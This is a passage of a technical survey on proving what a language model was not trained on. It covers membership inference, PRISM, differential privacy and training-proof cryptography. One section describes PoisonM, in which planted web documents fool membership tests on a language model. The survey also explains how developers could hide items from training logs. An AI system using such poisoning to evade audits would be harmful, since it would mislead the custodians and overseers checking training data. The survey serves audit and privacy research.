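Many membership inference tests for language models seemed to do well because the members and non-members differed in ways unrelated to training. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members, so a test can separate them by detecting references to recent events. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, noted that more than ten new methods had been proposed within months, most of them evaluated on data collected after the models were trained. Other researchers found that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the best reported attacks on several such benchmarks.

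Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, used a fairer comparison. They took members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from its test portion, removed overlapping text, and tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Most of the attacks did little better than guessing.

Later benchmarks mostly show similar results. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used Pythia models partway through training and compared text they had already been trained on with text scheduled for later in training. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

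*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts in OLMo 2's training data with texts outside it, matching the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of the 18 attacks tested had an average AUC of 0.68. Much of that came from curated maths problems, which were far easier to detect than other text. When the two groups were deliberately mismatched, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

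Attacks that use more compute do not solve the problem. Hayes et al. (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that strong attacks can succeed against language models but stay below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings. Many verdicts on individual examples also depended so much on randomness in training that they were no more stable than a coin flip. A negative result for one prohibited item might therefore have been positive if the developer had trained the same model with a different random seed.

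### The OLMo 2 experiment

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best measurement so far. The team repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining in the original order, but with some documents swapped in. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real, matched on source, length and difficulty, and chose at random which document in each pair the model would see. For comparison, they had the model from the original run, already published by OLMo 2's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, which had trained on the same data except for the swapped parts.

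The main results cover 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one exposure each. The test score is the difference between the two models' average log-probabilities for a document. In 85.4% of pairs, this score was higher for the document that the model had seen than for its partner, so one exposure has a measurable effect. But the AUC was only 0.767, and with a single threshold for all documents, the test identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A negative result from such a test would lower a 1% chance of membership to 0.97%.

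Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31.4%, though only to 12.5% for arXiv papers. All these figures rely on the twin, which a custodian would not normally have. Attacks without a comparison model had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57. Comparing the model with its published checkpoint from before this stage gave an AUC of 0.603, and comparing it with another official run trained on the same data in a different order gave 0.745. A developer could make a good comparison model by retraining without the suspect files, but it could then release that model instead.

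Repetition made members much easier to detect. The table shows results for arXiv papers. The last column shows the calculated effect of a negative result on a 1% chance that the data contained that many copies.

| Copies in the data | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.87% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.60% |
| 8 | 79% | 0.21% |

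The rates for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. Still, the test mostly misses items with one or two copies, which are the ones a model is least likely to be able to reproduce. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that an item was absent and probably somewhat better evidence that the model has not memorized it. How much better is unknown, because Banaei and colleagues measured changes in probability and did not try to extract the documents.

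The custodian's copy of an item may also differ from the one in the data. In one group, the model trained on the LaTeX source of arXiv papers. When Banaei and colleagues tested it with text from the PDFs of the same papers, the trace was only about 35% as strong, with a wide margin of error. A leaked letter that someone scanned and retyped could cause the same problem.

### When similar material triggers the test

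The OLMo 2 experiment also showed how a clean model can fail the test. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and training on it made the model better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen. This general improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

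Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found something similar in image classifiers. Attacks that seemed to make very few errors across a whole dataset often wrongly flagged pictures that closely resembled a training picture. The false positive rate was up to several thousand times higher on these lookalikes. They imagine a trial in which an auditor accuses a company of using private data, and the company discredits the test by producing any number of similar pictures that also test positive. They conclude that the attacks can identify which kinds of picture a model has memorized but not reliably which picture it trained on.

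A developer trying to prove that a stolen medical letter was absent from its training data might get a false positive if the data included many lawfully obtained medical letters. The custodian could correct for this only by comparing the letter's test result with those of similar letters that the model was certainly not trained on.

### Testing a whole collection

Evidence adds up quickly across documents. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate. By the same calculation, 30 pairs would be enough to detect it about 99% of the time, so a negative result would be strong evidence that the model had not trained on the collection. This could help a developer accused of training on an entire leaked archive, if the custodian had a close comparison model and similar documents known to be absent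 from the training data. With the published checkpoint as the comparison, detecting training 80% of the time takes 87 pairs.

The test would not help much if a web scrape had picked up only a few items from a long list. If one in a hundred of the custodian's items was in the data, the average trace would be a hundredth as large, and the test would need about 120,000 pairs to detect it 80% of the time. A test of a few hundred items could come back negative even if several of them had been in the data.

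### Is proving absence as hard as proving presence?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these tests can't support an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the item. The false positive rate is

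Pr[ T(f, x) is in S ], where f is a model trained on the data without x

Here x is the item, T is the test score, and S is the range of scores that counts as positive. To estimate this probability, the accuser would have to train many models the way the company did, but without x. An outsider does not know the company's data or methods and could not afford the training. The accuser therefore has no way to sample from the null hypothesis, which is that the company did not train on x.

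The usual substitute is to run the test on other documents that the model has not seen. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose half of the models not trained on x have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen document. A test that flags documents with a loss below 0.5 as training data will make no mistakes on the other unseen documents, but it will wrongly flag x for half of these models.

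Better-matched documents do not fully solve this, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model trains on that too. Some researchers have proposed comparing a published text with unpublished drafts. In response, Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have picked "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the book would still assign the published version a higher probability than one about Leo Osborne, because the web has so many pages about Harry Potter.

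They allow three exceptions. An owner can hide a random canary in the text before publishing it. A model that had not trained on the canary would rank it near the top of the possible strings only by chance. An owner can also watermark the text by favouring certain words according to a secret key, or extract a long, unpredictable passage from the model. They also accept membership inference in laboratory settings, where researchers control the training data and can retrain the model.

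The same objection applies to proving absence, and it is strongest for prohibited material. The hypothesis to reject is now that the model trained on x, so the relevant error rate is the miss rate, which is how often the test fails to detect x in a model that trained on it. A developer is better placed than an outside accuser because it knows its own methods and most of its data, and it can measure the miss rate on millions of documents that it knows were in the data. But the miss rate for x may differ from the rate for those documents, for the same reason as in the example with the two losses. Measuring the rate for x itself would require repeatedly training models on x. That would be expensive for a lawful document, and for an abuse image it would be indefensible even if a custodian could do it legally.

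The exceptions do little to show that an item was absent. A stolen medical letter would not have had a canary planted in it before the theft, and failing to extract the letter is much weaker evidence of absence than extracting it would be of presence.

Statistical guarantees for these tests also tend to protect against false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits the expected share of non-members among the items it flags. The method does not limit how many members it misses, so a developer could not cite the guarantee to show that an unflagged item was absent.

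### PRISM, a test built for absence

In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) try to prove absence directly. Their test, PRISM, relies on the observation that the same documents tend to be difficult for two language models that have never seen them. Training one of the models on those documents changes their order of difficulty for that model.

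PRISM scores each document by the probabilities a model assigns to the document's least predictable tokens, relative to those it assigns to other possible tokens at the same positions. It computes this score with three models. The target is the model under test. The reference is a model known not to have trained on the suspect documents, for example because its training data ended before they were published. The distilled model is a copy of the reference that the tester trains both on the suspect documents and to imitate the target. It stands in for a version of the target that had trained on those documents.

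The tester ranks the documents by score under each model and calculates

Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(distilled, target)

where ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the documents in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. If the target has not seen the documents, it should agree more with the reference, so Δ should be positive. To check that a positive Δ isn't a fluke, the tester draws 10,000 random samples from the documents, with repeats allowed, and recalculates Δ for each. The p-value is

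p = (1 + number of samples with Δ ≤ 0) / 10,001

and a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the target did not train on the set.

Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight sets of documents, including medical abstracts, emails and court opinions. Four Pythia models that had trained on none of them passed every time, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. They then further trained the smallest model on 6 billion tokens that included part of each set. PRISM did not clear this model for any of the eight parts it had trained on, with p-values from 0.11 to 1. It cleared the model for the unused part of seven sets and was inconclusive on the eighth.

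The method worked as intended on the medical abstracts. After the extra training, the model's correlation with the reference had fallen from 0.84 to 0.33, and its correlation with the distilled model had risen from 0.42 to 0.59.

The other sets are less reassuring. For five of the eight, Δ was still slightly positive after the model had trained on the documents, and PRISM avoided a wrong answer only because the difference was too small to be significant. For the arXiv papers, PRISM would probably have cleared the model by mistake if the sample had been about twice as large and the difference the same. The p-value limits errors only if training on a set makes Δ zero or negative, and these results suggest that it often does not.

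PRISM's results also depend on the choice of reference model. It made no false clearances with Pythia-1B as the reference, but with either of two smaller Pythia models it wrongly cleared three of the four sets tested. Shetty and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the smaller models' limited capacity. But they knew which data the target had trained on, and a tester who did not would have no direct way to tell that a reference was too small.

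PRISM is also unsuited to testing for a few rare items. It assumes that the model trained on either all of a data set or none of it, and Shetty and colleagues say it can't handle partial inclusion. If five documents out of 500 were in the training data, the rankings would hardly change, and PRISM would probably indicate that the model had trained on none of them. It needs about 100 documents and can't rank a single photograph or letter. The tester also has to train the distilled model on the suspect documents, so testing for prohibited items would create a new model that might have memorized them.

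Membership inference could be more useful for a leaked archive of several hundred documents, if the leak happened after a suitable reference model was trained and a custodian could lawfully run the test. Even then, a developer with a complete log of its training data could have the log searched instead, which would also show if only part of the archive was included.

### Planted data that reverses the verdict

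All these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the training data to distort the results. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) show in *What Really is a Member?* that an attacker can make a test give the wrong answer by planting text where a developer will collect it, such as on a public website. They call the attack PoisonM.

The researchers first had to decide what counts as a member, since a near copy of a text arguably should. One of their definitions counts a text as a member if any training document shares a run of seven tokens with it. An attacker can make a non-member look like a member by planting documents that fall just outside the definition but affect the model much as the text itself would. The attacker can also hide a member by replacing the matching document with one that still meets the definition but affects the model as an unrelated document would. The researchers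 used ten planted documents for the first attack, and one replacement was enough for the second.

They fine-tuned Pythia 6.9B on 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 target texts, many of which contained invented personal information. Under the seven-token definition, the best test's AUC fell from 0.647 on clean data to 0.089 after the attack, making it wrong far more often than right. The results of a test for whole collections also reversed, with its p-value rising from 0.007 to 0.999 for members and falling from 0.952 to below 0.001 for non-members.

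A better test would not necessarily resist this attack. Mangaokar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of a test's advantage over guessing on clean data and its advantage on poisoned data. The more closely the planted documents imitate the effect of the ones they replace, the lower this limit is. If the imitation is perfect, the limit is zero, so a test that beats guessing on clean data must do worse than guessing on poisoned data by at least the same amount. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, where each document has much more influence than in pretraining, so the attack may be harder on a web-scale dataset.

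Some of these reversals matter less for memorization than for membership. If a planted document shares only seven tokens with a stolen letter, the letter counts as a member by definition, but the model learns very little of the letter from that document. A test that reports "non-member" then gets the label wrong, even though the model may well have no copy of the letter. The opposite case is more worrying. The strictest definition counts only exact copies, so a planted document could differ from the target by a single token, and the model could learn nearly all of an item that, by that definition, was never in the data.

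## What does differential privacy guarantee about a rare item?

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the model during training, whereas extraction attempts, canaries and membership tests look for traces of memorization in a finished model. The limit is proved for the training procedure and holds for every possible record, so it covers a prohibited item even if nobody has identified the item or can lawfully hold it. However, the developer has to adopt differential privacy before training, the guarantee weakens quickly if the data contains several copies of the item, and the model performs noticeably worse.

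### The definition

Training twice on the same data usually gives two different sets of weights, because the program picks its batches at random and, in private training, also adds random noise. Let M(D) be the model that a training procedure M produces from a dataset D, and let D′ be a dataset that differs from D by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

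Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. For ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4.

The set S can be defined by any property of a model. For example, it could contain every model that would reproduce a certain stolen letter within a thousand attempts. If a model trained without the letter has a one-in-a-million chance of being in S, a model trained with it has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The guarantee only compares training with and without a record, so it doesn't stop a model from producing text that it could have produced without that record. It is also a property of the training procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the weights.

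### One step of DP-SGD

Developers usually get this guarantee from DP-SGD, a modified version of the standard training algorithm. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe a step as follows:

1. The program puts each training example in the batch with a small probability q, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
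3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, using clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the total.
5. It uses the noisy total to update the weights.

With clipping, a bizarre photograph whose gradient is 50 times the limit has no more influence than one whose gradient is exactly at the limit. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether that influence was there. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained this way, with a noise multiplier σ of about 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences of text. If the clipping limit C is 1, a single sequence can push the total by at most 1 in any direction, while the noise in that direction is typically about 0.6. A pattern shared by 100,000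 sequences can push the total by up to 100,000, so the noise barely affects it. A private model can therefore learn common patterns such as grammar without learning one person's phone number.

Each step leaks a little information, and a program called an accountant adds up the leakage to get ε for the whole run. ε grows roughly in proportion to q and to the square root of the number of steps, and shrinks as σ rises. The calculation assumes an attacker who knows every other training record and sees every noisy update. Real attackers are weaker, so the limit applies to them too.

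### One copy and ten copies

Suppose an attacker has some method of guessing the item from a model. Let S be the set of models for which the method gives the right answer, and let κ be the probability that it does so for a model trained without the item. Substituting κ into the definition gives

Pr[the attacker recovers the item] ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

If the item is a random nine-digit number, κ = 10⁻⁹ for a single guess. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, training on the number once raises the attacker's chance to at most about 7 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 135 million. The value of κ has to account for every guess the attacker can check, so an attacker who can check a million guesses has κ = 10⁻³, and the limit rises to about 0.7%.

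The definition covers one record at a time, and ten copies of the number are ten records. Each copy removed can change the probability of success by a factor of e². Ten copies can therefore raise it by a factor of e²⁰, which is about 485 million. The limit on that probability, which made success practically impossible with one copy, rises to about 0.5.

The allowance δ grows too. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, cites a standard lemma by which k copies turn (ε, δ) into (kε, k × e^(kε) × δ). VaultGemma's δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and for ten copies the lemma turns it into 0.53. Together with the 0.5 from the first term, this exceeds 1, so there is no limit at all. Applying the definition ten times in a row gives a smaller allowance:

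δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1) ≈ 0.008

The table uses this version, with VaultGemma's ε and δ. The last column is for an item that an attacker would almost never guess, such as a long passage.

| Copies in the data | Limit for a nine-digit number (κ = 10⁻⁹) | Limit for a long passage (κ = 10⁻³⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.00004% |
| 7 | 0.12% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 49% | 0.8% |
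| 12 | none | 46% |
| 13 | none | none |

By this calculation, the guarantee disappears at 13 copies, however unpredictable the item. Ganesh provides an exact calculation for DP-SGD that keeps δ fixed and lets ε rise instead, which helps with very unpredictable items. It can't help with short ones, because the true ε for k copies is at least k times the ε for one. A developer would need an ε of 0.2 or less, and therefore much more noise, to give ten copies the protection that VaultGemma gives one.

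### Tighter limits on reconstruction

The simple formula has a weakness even for a single copy. An attacker's chance of guessing a whole photograph is far below 10⁻¹⁰, so δ dominates the limit. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, avoid this by using another measure of privacy loss, ρ, which describes the effect of the noise more precisely. When ρ is less than ln(1/κ), the attacker's chance of success is at most

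exp( −(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)² )

κ is the best chance an attacker would have of guessing the item without seeing the model. A guess counts as correct if it is within a chosen distance of the original, so the limit covers near-copies as well as exact ones.

At ρ = 1, ε is at most about 8 when δ is 10⁻⁵. If the details of a photograph are as hard to guess as 1,000 coin flips, κ is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and training on one copy at this ρ raises the limit to about 10⁻²⁷⁹. Training on k copies multiplies √ρ by k, so ten copies raise the limit to about 10⁻¹¹⁶, which is still negligible. With 27 or more copies, the guarantee no longer sets a limit. For the nine-digit number, the limit is about three in a million with one copy, and there is no limit with five or more.

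A large ε can therefore give strong protection to something long and unpredictable. More generally, Balle and colleagues prove that if an attacker knows little about a record of d numbers, the chance of reconstructing it becomes negligible as d grows, provided ε grows more slowly than d.

But κ depends on which part of the item causes the harm. An attacker who already has most of a medical letter may want only the diagnosis, and if there are 100 plausible ones, κ is 1%. The simple formula then limits the attacker's chance to about 7% at ε = 2 and gives no limit at ε = 5. Balle and colleagues make the same point about a photograph of a car, where the licence plate may matter but not the background.

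Hayes and colleagues calculated the limit directly from DP-SGD's noise and sampling instead of deriving it from ε. They then built an attack to see how close it could come to that limit. The attacker knows the target is one of ten pictures, so a blind guess is right 10% of the time. For each candidate, the attacker works out the gradient it would have produced, measures how closely the noisy updates point in that direction, and picks the best match.

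For ε = 4, the simple formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. The new limit was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and about 35% when each step used nearly all the data. The attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively, so there was little room to tighten either limit. Two training runs with the same ε can therefore offer different protection against reconstruction. A developer should publish the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps as well as ε, so that others can calculate the limit on reconstruction.

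In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (October 2026), Bourne and Allison study how accurate a reconstruction can be rather than how often it succeeds. They first calculate an upper limit on the number of bits of information that training can reveal about a record, using only the noise levels and sampling rates. They then estimate how much uncertainty there is in pictures of that kind. If training reveals fewer bits than an accurate reconstruction needs, no attack can avoid some error.

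They express this error as a ratio, where 1 means that the attacker does no better than someone who ignores the model and guesses the average picture. At ε = 8, the ratio had to be at least 0.68 to 0.75, depending on which of four image collections was used. At ε = 16, it had to be at least 0.51 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and the classifier was only about one percentage point less accurate than a non-private one. With a measure of error closer to human perception, the minimum was 0.59.

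These figures are averages over all pictures of a given kind, and Bourne and Allison warn that an attacker could reconstruct particular records more accurately. A prohibited image may well be one of these unusual records. The calculation also assumes that records are drawn independently, but copies of one photograph on the web are not independent, and the paper leaves guarantees for groups of records to future work. Estimating the uncertainty requires sample pictures, so for abuse images a custodian would have to run that part of the calculation.

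### VaultGemma

VaultGemma has one billion parameters and was trained on the same data as Google's Gemma 2 models, about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a long document or several short ones packed together.

At that batch size, the program used each sequence about four times on average. The guarantee accounts for this reuse, but not for copies stored as separate sequences. VaultGemma's training data contained such copies because Google deliberately drew more heavily on its better sources. A single document could appear up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. With seven copies, the effective ε is 14, and the limit for a nine-digit number is the 0.12% in the table.

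Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences mention it, the model can generally provide it. This guarantee is ideal for a record that occurs once, but an abuse image or leaked letter that has circulated widely may be more like a fact that many sequences mention.

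Google also ran the standard discoverable extraction test on about a million passages from the training data, counting near-copies with up to 10% of the text changed as reproductions. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some. By the zero-hit formula, the true rate under this test is probably below three per million. Up to about 38,000 of the roughly 13 billion training sequences could still be extractable at that rate, so the test alone provides little evidence about any particular sequence. The theorem covers every sequence, including untested ones.

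VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. Sinha (2026) still used it in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, to show that the method works at production scale. However, VaultGemma has only a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

### What private training costs

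The table shows the share of questions that VaultGemma and two non-private models answered correctly on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

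Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The gap is widest in general knowledge, where answers often depend on facts that few documents mention.

Private training also needs more computing power for the same quality. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how best to divide a computing budget, and Google used their results to plan VaultGemma. Their main finding is that developers should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. Raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds data or computing power.

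Clipping is difficult for large models because it requires the length of each example's gradient, while ordinary training needs only their sum. Ullah, Aketi and Gupta (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, say that the memory this takes becomes prohibitive as models get larger and texts get longer. Their method estimates the lengths instead, and it matched the usual method's performance when fine-tuning a model with one billion parameters.

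*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports similar trouble at a later stage of training, when a model learns which of two answers people prefer. With DP-SGD at ε = 16, a three-billion-parameter model favoured the preferred answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% without privacy and 50% for guessing. Training took six times as long. Common systems for training large models split each model across many chips, which the paper says is incompatible with clipping each example's gradient separately.

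Private models also hallucinate more. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported about 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, a private model, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2, a larger model trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was trained before Wikipedia had articles on these topics.

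Ramesh and colleagues think that the noise is partly to blame, because it makes a model spread its probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A private model asked about a real patient might therefore invent a diagnosis. An invented diagnosis could also hurt the patient, but it wouldn't be a copy of the patient's record.

They also measured how many times a fact must appear in training before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, repeating each between 1 and 60 times per pass for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At an ε of 13 or below, it learned none of them, even after 900 exposures. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a model to learn facts, but it suggests that private training can prevent memorization even when an item has far too many copies for the theorem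 to give any limit.

### What breaks the guarantee

A long item can be larger than the privacy unit. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a leaked report of 5,000 tokens counts as at least five records. If the report was one of the documents that appeared seven times, it counts as at least 35, and the simple formula gives no limit on what the model learned from the report as a whole. The guarantee still covers a detail that occurs in only one sequence.

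Near-duplicates also count as separate records, so to use the theorem a developer needs an upper limit on the number of copies, including altered ones. A hash search can't supply that limit. A larger privacy unit helps when the developer knows which records belong together. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit where records can be matched to users. A developer working with web data could try to group near-duplicates the same way, but any copy it missed would count as a separate record.

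Later training can also undo the protection if the new data contains the item, because the model can memorize it then. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma reproduced almost half of the private values that appeared 50 times in the data used for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data without the item, or any other change a developer makes without using it, cannot weaken the guarantee for that item.

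The reverse order is no better, because fine-tuning an ordinary model with DP-SGD guarantees privacy only for the fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, because it may already have memorized sensitive text that private fine-tuning doesn't erase.

Finally, the theorem applies to the algorithm as written, and the program may differ slightly from it. The usual calculation of ε assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. Shuffling the data and cutting it into equal batches is easier, and Google did something close to this before changing its method for VaultGemma. A developer who shuffled the data but reported the ε for independent sampling could overstate the protection. VaultGemma's program also combined 64 partial batches at each step and added noise to each, so a wrong scaling factor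 could have left too little noise without any visible sign.

Some errors are harmless because they overstate ε. Ganesh found that rounding problems could make a widely used Google tool report an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records when the true value was finite. An error that understates ε is more dangerous because the result looks reassuring. An audit with canaries can catch a large error of this kind, but it can't show that the code is correct.

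### Is a large ε worthless?

The common rule of thumb that differential privacy is meaningful only when ε is small, around 1, is right for membership. At ε = 10, the definition allows an attacker to tell with 99.995% accuracy whether a record was in the data. Bourne and Allison cite a widely used scale that calls an ε of up to 1 strong, up to 10 reasonable and anything higher weak. They note that only the strong range is based on a guarantee. The other two are based on common practice and on how known attacks perform.

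A developer who wants to show that a model holds no reproducible copy of a photograph does not need to hide whether the photograph was in the training data. An attacker needs thousands of bits of information to reconstruct the photograph, but only one to know that it was in the data. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard definition's attacker, who knows every record but one, is far too strong to guide the choice of ε in many real settings. It proves limits on reconstruction for a more realistic attacker who knows only what the data is like in general.

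Experiments support this. Balle and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct a missing training image from a classifier's weights, and it succeeded on ordinary classifiers. DP-SGD stopped the attack even with a large ε, and accuracy on handwritten digits barely fell. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, an image classifier adapted with DP-SGD was 61.9% accurate at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without privacy. Requiring ε = 1 would therefore have greatly reduced accuracy. For text, Noor and colleagues found that DP-SGD at ε = 5 prevented all extraction in their tests, even of values that appeared 50 times, for which the definition allows an effective ε of 250.

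But stopping known attacks is weaker than a guarantee, because attacks improve. A year after Balle and colleagues published their attack, Hayes and colleagues described one that used the intermediate updates and was orders of magnitude more accurate at large ε. It began to work well on handwritten digits when ε was between 100 and 1,000, and on small colour photographs when ε was between 1,000 and 10,000. An attacker with only the finished model doesn't have those updates, but someone might find another way to get the same information.

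A large ε is therefore still useful for a long, unpredictable item with only a few copies, because the tighter limits apply no matter which attacks exist. These limits also apply to image generators, but the image experiments described here all used classifiers, so they don't show how good a privately trained generator would be. For a short secret, or an item that may have dozens of copies, the only evidence of protection at a large ε is that attacks have failed, and a developer should say so.

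## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on without revealing it?

A developer who logs every training file can ask a custodian to search the log for prohibited items, but outsiders have to trust that the log is complete, and a developer who finds a prohibited item has a motive to delete the entry. Cryptography could tie a model's weights to a fixed record of the training data, and a custodian could check its list against that record without either side showing its data to the other. Researchers have built most of the components, but the methods that need little compute can easily miss a single hidden item, and the rigorous ones are still too slow for training a large model from scratch.

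### Commitments and proofs

A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To make one, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of a file combined with a secret random number, then publishes the hash. The developer can't substitute a different file later, because finding another one with the same hash is practically impossible. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the file by hashing likely candidates.

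A developer can commit to billions of files at once by hashing each file, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash, called a Merkle root, remains. To prove that a file is in the collection, the developer reveals one neighbouring hash at each level. For five billion files this takes 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

A hash chain is a record of a sequence of events in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an entry changes every later hash. A developer could add an entry for every step of training and publish the hashes as training proceeds.

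These tools stop a developer from changing the record later, but they don't show that the record was accurate when it was made. A developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind and acknowledges that checking the ledger doesn't verify that the training happened as recorded.

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The developer writes the computation as a large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges. If any equation is false, the developer will almost certainly fail. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as one showing that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset while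 revealing nothing else about the model or the dataset.

### Checking a transcript of training

In 2023, such proofs were far too slow for large models, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) proposed a statistical substitute called proof of training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier its data, code and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). The verifier then looks for signs of brief overfitting, since a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. If the developer trained on certain data between two checkpoints, the advantage on that data should peak at the second one.

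Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, saving 18 checkpoints. By sampling 1% of the data, they could tell when a developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of what it claimed to have used. The tests used about 1.3% as much computing power as the training. The method derives the order of the data from hashes of the data itself to stop a developer from choosing a convenient order afterwards. Changing one bit of one file changes the whole order.

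A developer hiding a prohibited item would leave it out of the record, and the method is much weaker at detecting omissions than at detecting false claims of having used data. The verifier can't test for overfitting to a text it doesn't know about. It can only notice that the weights moved further than expected between two checkpoints. In the experiments, this exposed a developer who added computer code amounting to 5% of the data for one segment of training. The added code was about 25 million tokens, or 50,000 times the length of a 500-token medical letter. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't catch small additions.

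A verifier can also repeat some of the training and compare the weights. Normally the results differ slightly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The verifier has to tolerate these differences, which could hide a small addition to the training data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by fixing the order of every operation. Anyone can replay any training step of the 1.6-billion-parameter model on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Even one undeclared letter would almost certainly show up if someone replayed the step that used it. However, the team had to publish the whole dataset. A developer whose data might contain abuse images can't do that, because it would distribute any such images.

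Replaying only some of the steps takes less computation but can miss a bad one. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calculates that an auditor who checks 10 random steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of selecting the bad step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of selecting at least one if there are ten.

### Proving every update

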